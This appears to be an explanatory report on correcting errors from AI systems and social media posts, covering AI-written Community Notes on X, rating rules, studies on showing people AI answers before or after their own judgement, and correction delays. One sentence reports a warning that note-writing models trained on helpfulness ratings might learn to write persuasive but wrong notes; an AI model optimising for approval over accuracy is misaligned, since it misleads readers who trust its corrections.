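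The Community Writer picks posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for notes and from replies such as "@grok is this true?". One model predicts which posts could earn a published note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, and other models discard the weak drafts. The system deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. In June the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, and X published about 3,600. The leading example of correcting claims after release therefore depends on heavy checking of the corrections before they are released.

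This filtering saves raters' time. The Community Writer produced more than half of the published notes while using 22% of all ratings. But corrections still lag behind claims. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed arrived within nine minutes of publication, but the typical post took three hours.

These figures also give some support to the case for drawing on readers' knowledge. Of the posts with a published note, 30% had proposals only from human writers, though 42% had proposals only from AI writers. Miller and colleagues observe that human notes often do well on fast-moving stories and on topics that require a sense of context.

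Outsiders did not know at first who was behind most of the AI notes. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI contributors had written half of all visible notes, and attributed this influence to "hobbyists and researchers". In October, DiResta (2026) revealed in *Briefing* that X itself ran the six accounts that had written over 90% of AI notes in September and 55% of all published notes. About 9% of their proposals succeeded, a rate similar to that of other leading bots. X's advantage is that it can run Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay.

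X created Community Notes partly so that the company would not have to make decisions about misinformation itself. Human raters still decide which notes appear, but X's software now chooses many of the posts and drafts many of the notes they consider. When the false claim comes from Grok, as with the police video it wrongly called fake, a note writer built on Grok could make the same mistake or find nothing to correct.

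Ratings also measure helpfulness, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Li and colleagues warned in their 2025 proposal that models might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, and X has since trained one of its two Grok writers on what people found helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others in which 97% of a sample of notes on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate, though people, not AI models, wrote those notes.

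### What outside researchers found

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Li had worked with X's team on the 2025 proposal, but this test did not use X's writer. Their writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and they compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

Raters slightly preferred the AI notes to the human ones. Among people near the political centre, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave equal ratings 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

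Yet X published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. On posts that had both, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, a difference that can determine whether a note is published. Under the scoring formula, a note with an average leftover of 0.55 scores 0.47 after 51 ratings and is published, but after 22 it scores 0.39 and is not yet published.

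Differences in access may explain why the AI writer arrived late while the Community Writer tended to arrive first. X opens its larger, faster feeds only to writers with a good record. In June 2026, 64% of the notes by AI writers other than the Community Writer were on posts from the smallest feed, where the typical post was already ten hours old.

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute of all notes from September 2025 to March 2026, seems to favour AI more strongly. X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but much of that gap could come from the choice of posts. AI writers can choose only from posts that users have already flagged, and human notes on such posts in Li and Bakker's sample also had a success rate of 18%. AI writers added notes but did not get a quicker decision on each one. Among notes that received a verdict,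 the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance.

AI writers are also worse at recognizing when a post needs no correction. In Li and Bakker's test, raters called the note unnecessary in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only a joke. Li and Bakker's writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because it lacked tools for detecting fakes. This weakness is serious if such writers are to correct other AI systems.

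### When readers help to revise a note

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which use readers' knowledge more directly. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes that went through seven or more versions improved most. Suggestions that disputed a draft's main claim were among the most useful. Contributors found faults that the model had missed, although nearly half of their suggestions contained nothing verifiable.

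X still published only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions. With five ratings and an average leftover of 0.8, a note scores only 0.29. X treats each revision as a new note, so earlier ratings do not carry over. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts may explain some of the difference, since three-quarters of them had no other proposed note. De and colleagues suggest carrying earlier ratings forward and alerting the people who gave them.

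### The shortage of raters

Machines can now draft corrections on demand, but volunteers still have to rate them. X publishes about one proposed note in ten. According to DiResta, 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings, a share that has hardly changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is roughly the minimum for publication. A published note reduces further sharing, but it often arrives after most people have seen the post.

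X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit so that raters aren't overloaded. The limit depends on the writer's published notes minus its rejected ones, divided by the total. A writer with a result of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. R Street Institute would also send raters first to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that if people rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, X would publish about 6,200 of them. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which is doubtful. Some probably went unrated because nobody thought the post worth correcting.

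More raters would not get every accurate note released either. DiResta built an AI writer to check claims about American elections, and *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false allegations of a rigged count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the allegations, and people and AI systems proposed notes, but none passed the rating stage. Requiring agreement across political lines makes notes more credible to people who distrust official fact-checkers, but it leaves some of the most divisive falsehoods without a correction.

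### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes to publish a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of earlier notes that X published on any topic. The rule divides raters into two sides by viewpoint and uses four measures for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people with more extreme views. A new note must match or beat an earlier published note on all eight measures.

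Suppose X published a note that had support of 4 on the left and 3 on the right. A new note with support of 5 on the left and 3 on the right passes that part of the comparison. One with 9 and 2 fails, because more support on the left cannot make up for less on the right.

The rule publishes a note that matches or beats at least five published notes, unless a rejected note does at least as well on every measure. The note also needs total support worth about eight typical ratings, and it must still pass if one more person on either side opposes it as strongly as the rule allows. Unlike X's formula, the rule never counts a supporting rating against a note.

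Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 by replaying their ratings in the order they arrived. X had published 91,670 of these notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X had not, but it missed 22,596 that X had published. Laprevotte therefore suggests using the rule alongside X's own system. For notes selected by both, the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X. On average, it would have been 9.3 hours earlier, because X took a very long time to publish some notes.

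Laprevotte compared quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. Of their clear verdicts on the added notes, 86% were favourable, compared with 91% for all the notes X published. But releasing notes sooner meant that about a third of the added notes no longer met the rule's own standard once later ratings had arrived. X could withdraw those notes, but some readers would already have seen them.

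In Laprevotte's simulations, the rule also made notes harder for one account to block but easier for a group to get published. One established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's system. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%, and a false note under a true post is another error that someone has to correct.

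With the rule added to X's own system, about 15% of the proposed notes in the replay would have appeared, instead of 11%. A replay cannot show how earlier publication would affect the ratings a note later receives. The rule also would not remove the shortage of raters, because a note would still need support from several people.

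## The case for letting people judge before they see the AI's answer

Community Notes don't help check private answers, such as a diagnosis an AI suggests to a doctor. But the doctor has the scan and the training to interpret it, and people who favour delayed display want the doctor to use both before seeing the AI's answer.

The argument for judging first is that a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer provides independent evidence about whether it is right. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly, an AI reads 85% correctly, each scan shows either a fracture or no fracture, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the radiologist answers first, the two will agree on 71% of scans (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15), and when they agree they will be right about 96% of the time. On the other 29%, the AI will be right only 59% of the time, so the hospital knows which scans need another look. If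 the radiologist instead sees the AI's answer first and always accepts it, 15% of the answers will still be wrong, but the hospital will have no disagreements to help it find them.

### A second person to break the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, take this reasoning furthest. In their method, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. If *p* is the chance that a person is right, *a* is the chance that the AI is right, and all their mistakes are unrelated, then:

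chance of a correct result = p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with whichever is right. With the radiologist's figures, the sum is 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 0.912, which is higher than the accuracy of either the first person or the AI alone.

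Real mistakes are related, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues therefore tested the method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on skin lesions, deepfake videos, news headlines and other material. They combined answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice, but they did not run a live trial. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

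The tree needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and some of the gain presumably comes from that extra work. The result also depends on who breaks the ties. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, people from the weakest third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice if a strong performer broke the ties, but one point worse if another weak performer did.

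The tree did not protect people from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI and the tie-breaker often confirmed them. The tree was more accurate overall because it did about 10 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. Judging independently helped mainly by keeping people from rejecting correct answers.

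### Ways to delay an answer

A second expert is expensive, so most designs rely on one person. In the two-step workflow, the insurance assessor with the water-damage claim enters an estimate of £5,000, sees the AI's estimate of £8,000 and then decides on a final figure. Researchers have long used the same sequence to measure how much people rely on advice. They call it the "judge-advisor system", which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as a classic framework.

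With a forced wait, the software hides the £8,000 figure for, say, 30 seconds after the assessor opens the file. With an answer on request, the figure stays hidden until the assessor clicks a button. Another design shows the figure immediately but keeps the assessor on the page longer when the AI has low confidence in it. This also aims to give the assessor time to think, although it doesn't strictly delay the display.

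Only the two-step workflow records the person's first answer, which the software needs to detect a disagreement with the AI. An assessor can spend a forced wait looking at a phone, or click the button before reading the file. Extra time on doubtful cases helps only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well, and it doesn't help with mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

### The early experiments

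The best-known comparisons date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly used online workers and simple or simulated AI systems. The results are now dated, but they established the pattern that later studies have tested.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion at once. Others answered first, waited 30 seconds, or clicked to see it, and the researchers pooled these three forms of delay. The results for the meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient were:

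| | AI shown at once | AI delayed | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, delay more than tripled the share of right answers, but people who had no AI did far better still. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with delay and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these nearly equal totals imply that delay lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right. The three forms of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a written first answer to a pause.

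Delaying the AI's answer also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking found both the right ingredient and its best replacement 11% of the time with the delay and 2% without it. Everyone else did so 6% of the time with the delay and 3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of finding just the ingredient.

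Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, left the AI's answer on the screen and instead varied how long people had to decide. They trained 47 people to predict from a student's record whether the student would pass a class, and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They reversed some of the AI's correct predictions. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67% when they had 25 seconds. This suggests that some anchoring happens because people start from the AI's answer and run out of time before they have moved far enough from it.

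In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. The extra time alone made little difference. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who were also told its confidence were right 44% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI and 62% among people working without AI. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without AI.

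Time pressure makes the order of answers matter more. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. In an experiment with 316 participants, those under time pressure followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before giving their own answer. The researchers could predict from the first half of a session who would rely too heavily on the AI in the second half. Answering first slows people down, so the researchers suggest requiring it mainly from those likely to over-rely on the AI.

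### What happened when radiologists went first

None of those participants were experts at their task. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI the company was considering flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags.

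The radiologists who saw the flags from the start accepted 71% of them, compared with 65% among those who answered first. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, where the rates were 76% and 65%. For critical findings, they were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when an animal's life might be at risk, and so relied less on the flags.

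Answering first made radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. On findings where experts rarely disagree, and the correct answer is therefore most certain, the group that answered first was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately, while the AI alone scored 94%. The study had too few radiologists to reliably detect differences this small.

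After giving their own answers, the radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. They took no longer than the other group (both took about 190 seconds per image), partly because they often looked only briefly at the AI's answer.

A more serious problem for the case for delay is that the radiologists rarely asked for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues let them mark any finding for which they wanted a colleague's opinion. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI's output from the start asked for a second opinion 11% of the time, and those who had answered first did so 6% of the time. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These figures are rough because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but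 they suggest that committing to an answer made people surer of it. A hospital that wants disagreement to trigger another look should have its software send the case to a colleague automatically, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

### Newer tests with language models

Language models changed the task by letting doctors paste in a whole case and discuss it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Some saw the AI's diagnosis first. Others made their own diagnosis using conventional resources, pasted it in with the case, and then saw the AI's diagnosis and a comparison of the two.

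Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored about 87%. On the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI answered first. Among doctors who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, so they revised their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists had.

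The trial also exposed a problem that could not have arisen in the early experiments, where the AI never saw the person's answer. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctors' answers had anchored the AI, so a doctor who takes such a list as confirmation is partly seeing their own opinion repeated. To prevent this, the software should send the model the case without the doctor's answer and compare the two answers afterwards.

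*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, November 2026), a small study, gives the most favourable result for answering first. Its 130 participants in Britain tried two well-known puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One was the bat-and-ball problem. In its usual form, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people say 10p, but the answer is 5p. People without AI scored 33%, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%, and people who could consult it after a first attempt scored 67%. The last group had scored only 38% on the first attempt, so most of the improvement came after they could consult ChatGPT.

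But ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always correct, so the result cannot show that a first attempt protects people against its errors. It shows that people made better use of good advice, perhaps mainly because they asked for more of it. Participants chose from three preset questions for ChatGPT. Those who had made a first attempt asked an average of 1.33, and those with access from the start asked 0.63. Trying the puzzle first may have shown people that it was harder than it looked. Hussein Keke and colleagues also let people skip the first attempt, and those who made one had two chances at each puzzle, which may account for some of the gain.

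### The first answer as an anchor

The main objection to delayed display is that people anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's. A person who has written down £5,000 has a figure to defend, and may dismiss the AI's £8,000 even when it is right. The radiologists' 70 revisions fit this explanation. So do the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, in which people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted their first answer. When people who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie in such disagreements, they chose that answer 71% of the time. The same reluctance to switch helped when the AI was wrong, because people then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

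People do revise their first answers after seeing an AI's, however. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each was over 21. An AI then said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants gave a final estimate. On average they moved seven percentage points towards the AI's answer. They hardly moved when it confirmed a confident first estimate, and moved furthest when it contradicted one. This is partly because someone who starts at 95% can rise by only five points but can fall much further. Because everyone answered first, the experiment could not measure how much further people would have moved if they had seen the AI's answer at the start.

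Whether the person's anchor does more harm than the AI's depends largely on how good the AI is. For a question with two possible answers, Rastogi and colleagues break accuracy down like this:

accuracy = share of cases where the AI is right × how often people then agree with it + share where it is wrong × how often people then disagree

Suppose that answering first lowers people's agreement with right answers from 90% to 85%, and raises their rejection of wrong ones from 30% to 50%. The result depends on the AI's own accuracy:

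| AI's accuracy | People see the AI at once | People answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 71% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 84% | 81.5% |

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer are more likely to reject it. This makes them more accurate when the AI is weak but less accurate when it is strong, because they then reject more right answers than wrong ones. The case for delay on grounds of overall accuracy therefore weakens as AI systems improve. Delay can still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one, for example if the AI recommends an unnecessary operation.

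### How the same data led to two conclusions

Delaying the AI's answer can also affect people's judgement in ways that total accuracy doesn't show. In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an AI's prediction together with the defendant's profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. They found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the rates of different kinds of error.

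Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and concluded that it had mattered whether people judged before or after seeing the AI's answer. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. Someone can have the right level of reliance and still choose badly. If the AI is right in six of ten disagreements, a person who follows it in six may include some where it is wrong.

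To separate these faults, they compare four scores. The *baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal chooser who uses all the available information to decide whom to follow in each case. The *constrained benchmark* is the score of an equally skilled chooser who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The last is the participants' actual score. Then:

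reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 72 correct answers in 100, the benchmark is 76, the constrained benchmark is 74 and the participants score 71. The reliance loss is 2/4 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is 3/4 = 0.75. The participants lose some accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, but they lose more by following it in the wrong cases.

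In the re-arrest data, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss, meaning that the extent to which they followed the AI was closer to ideal. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at telling when the AI was right. The original analysis compared raw scores, in which these effects can partly cancel. Guo and colleagues also found that the baseline was slightly higher in the group that saw the AI's prediction at once. That group could have scored higher by following a simple rule, so it made poorer use of the information it had when it only matched the other group's score.

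The two analyses are compatible. Answering first did not make people's predictions noticeably more accurate, but it brought their reliance on the AI closer to the right level. To tell good advice from bad, people still need something that delaying the AI's answer does not provide, such as evidence about when the AI tends to fail.

### When the AI supplies ideas

Delaying access to an AI can do harm when people want options from it rather than an answer. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three a product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams could use a language model only during the search, and others only during selection. Experts rated the second group's work 0.62 standard deviations less creative than the first group's, although both had the model for 15 minutes and used it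 at similar rates. The second group did no better than teams without AI.

The early group built up about 20 ideas and cut them to fewer than three. The late group began selecting with about four, then asked the model for more and added them without comparing them much. Only 5% of the late group's submitted text had existed before selection began, compared with 22% for teams without AI. So the late group largely abandoned its own first ideas, whereas the radiologists stuck to their first diagnoses.

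We can learn little from this experiment about checking claims, because a product idea is not true or false in the way a diagnosis is. Even in creative work, a short delay before seeing the AI's ideas may help people keep their own ideas independent. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qin and others in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking of their own ideas converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. But a team should see the AI's ideas early enough to have time to reject most of them.

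### Readers with no answer of their own

All these designs need a reader who can answer without help. If the two people in a hybrid confirmation tree are guessing between two answers, each has a 50% chance of being right. With an AI that is 85% accurate, the tree's accuracy is 0.425 + 0.0375 + 0.2125 = 0.675, far worse than the AI alone. People were also close to guessing on fake hotel reviews, which they identified only 51% of the time when working alone. On that task, Berger and colleagues found that the tree did worse than people with AI advice in three of the comparisons where the AI explained its answers.

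People often know when they have no answer, but AI advice can stop them from admitting it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose not to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it, even though the advice could be wrong. When offered money for accuracy, people with advice still chose not to answer only 7% of the time. A two-step workflow that accepts "I don't know" as a first answer would at least record that the person had no independent view. The software could then send the AI's answer to someone who has one, or check it against a source.

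People often ask chatbots questions they can't answer themselves. Someone who asks whether an airline owes them a refund for a cancelled flight, for example, usually doesn't know the rules. If the chatbot makes them guess first, their guess is no evidence about the rules, and if it happens to match a wrong answer, they may trust that answer more.

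## How far corrections travel compared with the original claim

Readers who can't judge an AI's answer depend on someone else to find the error and tell them. People who would release claims at once and people who would check them first make opposite assumptions about whether this usually happens in time.

Researchers have measured correction lag, correction reach and the correction's total audience, which people can mistake for its reach. Suppose 100,000 people read a false post. An hour later a newspaper corrects it in an article that a million people read, but only 2,000 of them had read the post. The correction lag is one hour and the correction has ten times the audience of the claim, but the correction reach is only 2%, because 98,000 of the post's readers don't see the article.

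### Early measurements

For *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) collected tweets from October 2015 to January 2016 that linked to 71 fake-news sites or six fact-checking sites. The rises and falls in the two sets of tweets lined up best when fact-checking was taken to follow fake news by about 13 hours. This lag is between the two overall streams of tweets. Apart from two examples, the researchers did not match false stories with the articles debunking them, so we can learn little from it about stories that nobody debunked. Tweets linking to fake news outnumbered those linking to fact checks by about eight to one, partly because the researchers followed many more fake-news sites.

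Zubiaga and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, worked with journalists who followed rumours about nine news events, including the Sydney siege and the Charlie Hebdo shooting. Of the 227 rumours that turned out true or false, the journalists could identify the tweet that settled the matter for only 129. Among those, the median true rumour took about two hours to settle and the median false one more than 14, perhaps because officials can confirm an event more easily than they can rule one out. The 14-hour figure leaves out many of the hardest cases, since those were never matched to a settling tweet. The early burst of retweets for an unsettled rumour usually faded in less than 20 minutes.

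Neither team could tell whether the people who saw a falsehood also saw its correction. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler measured this directly in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* by combining a survey with records of the web pages that 2,525 Americans visited in the last weeks of the campaign. They estimated that 44.3% of Americans visited an untrustworthy news site and 25.3% read an article by one of four national fact-checkers. The fact-checkers seemed to reach the right people, since 42% of those who visited an untrustworthy site also read a fact check of some kind, compared with about 12% of everyone else.

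But most of these fact checks were about other stories. Of the 111 people who read an article that a fact-checker had debunked, only three, or 2.7%, read the debunking. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%, and web records miss corrections that people hear from a friend or on television. Still, a fact-checker who looked only at the size of its audience would have badly overestimated how many misled people it reached. Few readers seem to have checked the stories themselves either. They turned to Google within 30 seconds after only 2.0% of visits to untrustworthy sites, about half the rate for serious news sites.

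### How long notes take on X

X attaches a Community Note to the post itself, so people don't have to find the correction elsewhere. This solves the problem Guess and colleagues found, but only for people who see the post after the note appears.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, timed 30,791 English-language notes on health posts, written up to August 2025. The median post waited 10.4 hours for its first note, and raters took a median of 7.2 hours more to reach a verdict. The slower cases took days:

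| Share of cases completed | From post to first note | From first note to first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 50% | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 75% | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| 90% | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

The waiting times cover only notes that got a verdict, and 87.9% never did. Raters can also find a note unhelpful. They rated 2,971 notes helpful, fewer than one in ten, so at most 12% of the 25,484 posts ended up with a note the public could see. Some of the other posts were presumably accurate and needed no note.

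By the time a Community Note appears on an X post, most of the sharing is over. Renault and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found that a tweet got about half of its retweets in its first five hours and 80% within 16 hours, while notes took 15.5 hours on average to appear. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in their research review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, cite a similar result that only 13.5% of the helpful notes were in place by the time half of a post's spread was over.

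*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer average of 65.7 hours from post to published note, for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Notes that appear many days after a post can raise this kind of average, so the medians are a better guide to the usual wait. AI writers have since increased the number of notes, but a verdict still appears to take about six hours, based on R Street Institute's figures.

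### Why a strong effect can come too late

Community notes on X discourage sharing once they appear. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X published notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the note by combining posts that never got a published one, weighted so that their earlier views, likes, replies and reposts matched those of the noted post.

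In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than it would have without the note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only 11.6%. Both figures describe the same 259 missing reposts. Without a note, the average post would have received 2,234. It already had about 1,672 when the note appeared, so it would have gained another 562, and with the note it gained 303 instead:

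reduction after the note = 259 / 562 = 46%

reduction overall = 259 / 2,234 = 12%

The two are linked by how much of the spread is still to come:

overall reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

Only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the average note appeared. Even a note that stopped all further sharing would therefore have cut the total by only 25%. A better-written note can't get past that limit, but an earlier one can. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note arrived:

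| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways from posts that get slow ones, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. But in the first three groups, late notes discouraged further sharing nearly as well as quick ones. They prevented less sharing overall because more of it had already happened.

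Early studies of Community Notes on X seemed to disagree partly because they measured different periods of a post's spread. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that expanding the system had no significant effect on retweets or likes of misleading posts. It compared total engagement before and after the expansion, so its totals included all the sharing that took place before a note arrived. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) looked at what happened to a post once people could see its note, and found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62.0% on average.

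Slaughter and colleagues' view counts also give a rough estimate of how far corrections travel. The average post with a note had 2.73 million views, about 1.02 million of them after the note appeared, so the correction was on display for roughly 37% of views. That is far higher than 2.7%, but one person can view a post more than once, and someone who sees a note may not read it. The estimate also covers only posts that got a note. X published no note on 83% of the posts in the study, so viewers of any false posts in that group saw no correction from a note.

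Some X users delete a post after it gets a Community Note. Chuai and colleagues found that notes roughly doubled the odds of deletion. Renault and colleagues found that users had deleted 15.8% of tweets whose notes scored just above X's threshold for publication, compared with 8.6% of tweets whose notes scored just below it. Deleting a post stops it from spreading but also removes the note, so people who already saw the post lose the place where they were most likely to find the correction.

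### Taking the claim down

Platforms can also remove a post themselves. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, studied this for illegal content, such as incitement to violence or breaches of copyright. They simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts that post messages and reshare what they see. At every step, the platform had a fixed chance of removing each illegal item, which gives this formula for the share of items still online after a time *t*:

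share still online = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the average delay before removal. If τ is one day, 37% of the items are still online after one day and 14% after two.

When the average delay before removal was below nine hours, it cut both the amount of illegal content in people's feeds and the number of people who saw any by 95% to 100%. With an average delay of one day, the number of people who saw any fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference. Truong and colleagues then estimated the real delays from records that platforms filed with the European Union for 2024. The averages were about six days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube.

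The nine-hour threshold is probably too long for a viral falsehood. A tweet that gets half its retweets in five hours has mostly spread by the ninth hour, so removing it then could not prevent 95% of the exposure. The simulation also gives illegal content the same appeal as other content.

Truong and colleagues note that most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a complaint and acting on it. This matters for AI errors too, because it suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the content or complains about it. A rule that made platforms respond faster to complaints would not shorten that part of the delay. Removing a false claim can also limit how many people see it, but those who have already seen it don't learn that it was false.

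### Quick replies and late notes

Ordinary users correct posts much faster than Community Notes does. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, found that 99.3% of posts with a note received a fact-checking reply within two hours. The median wait was six minutes for the first such reply and 9.7 hours for someone to write a note.

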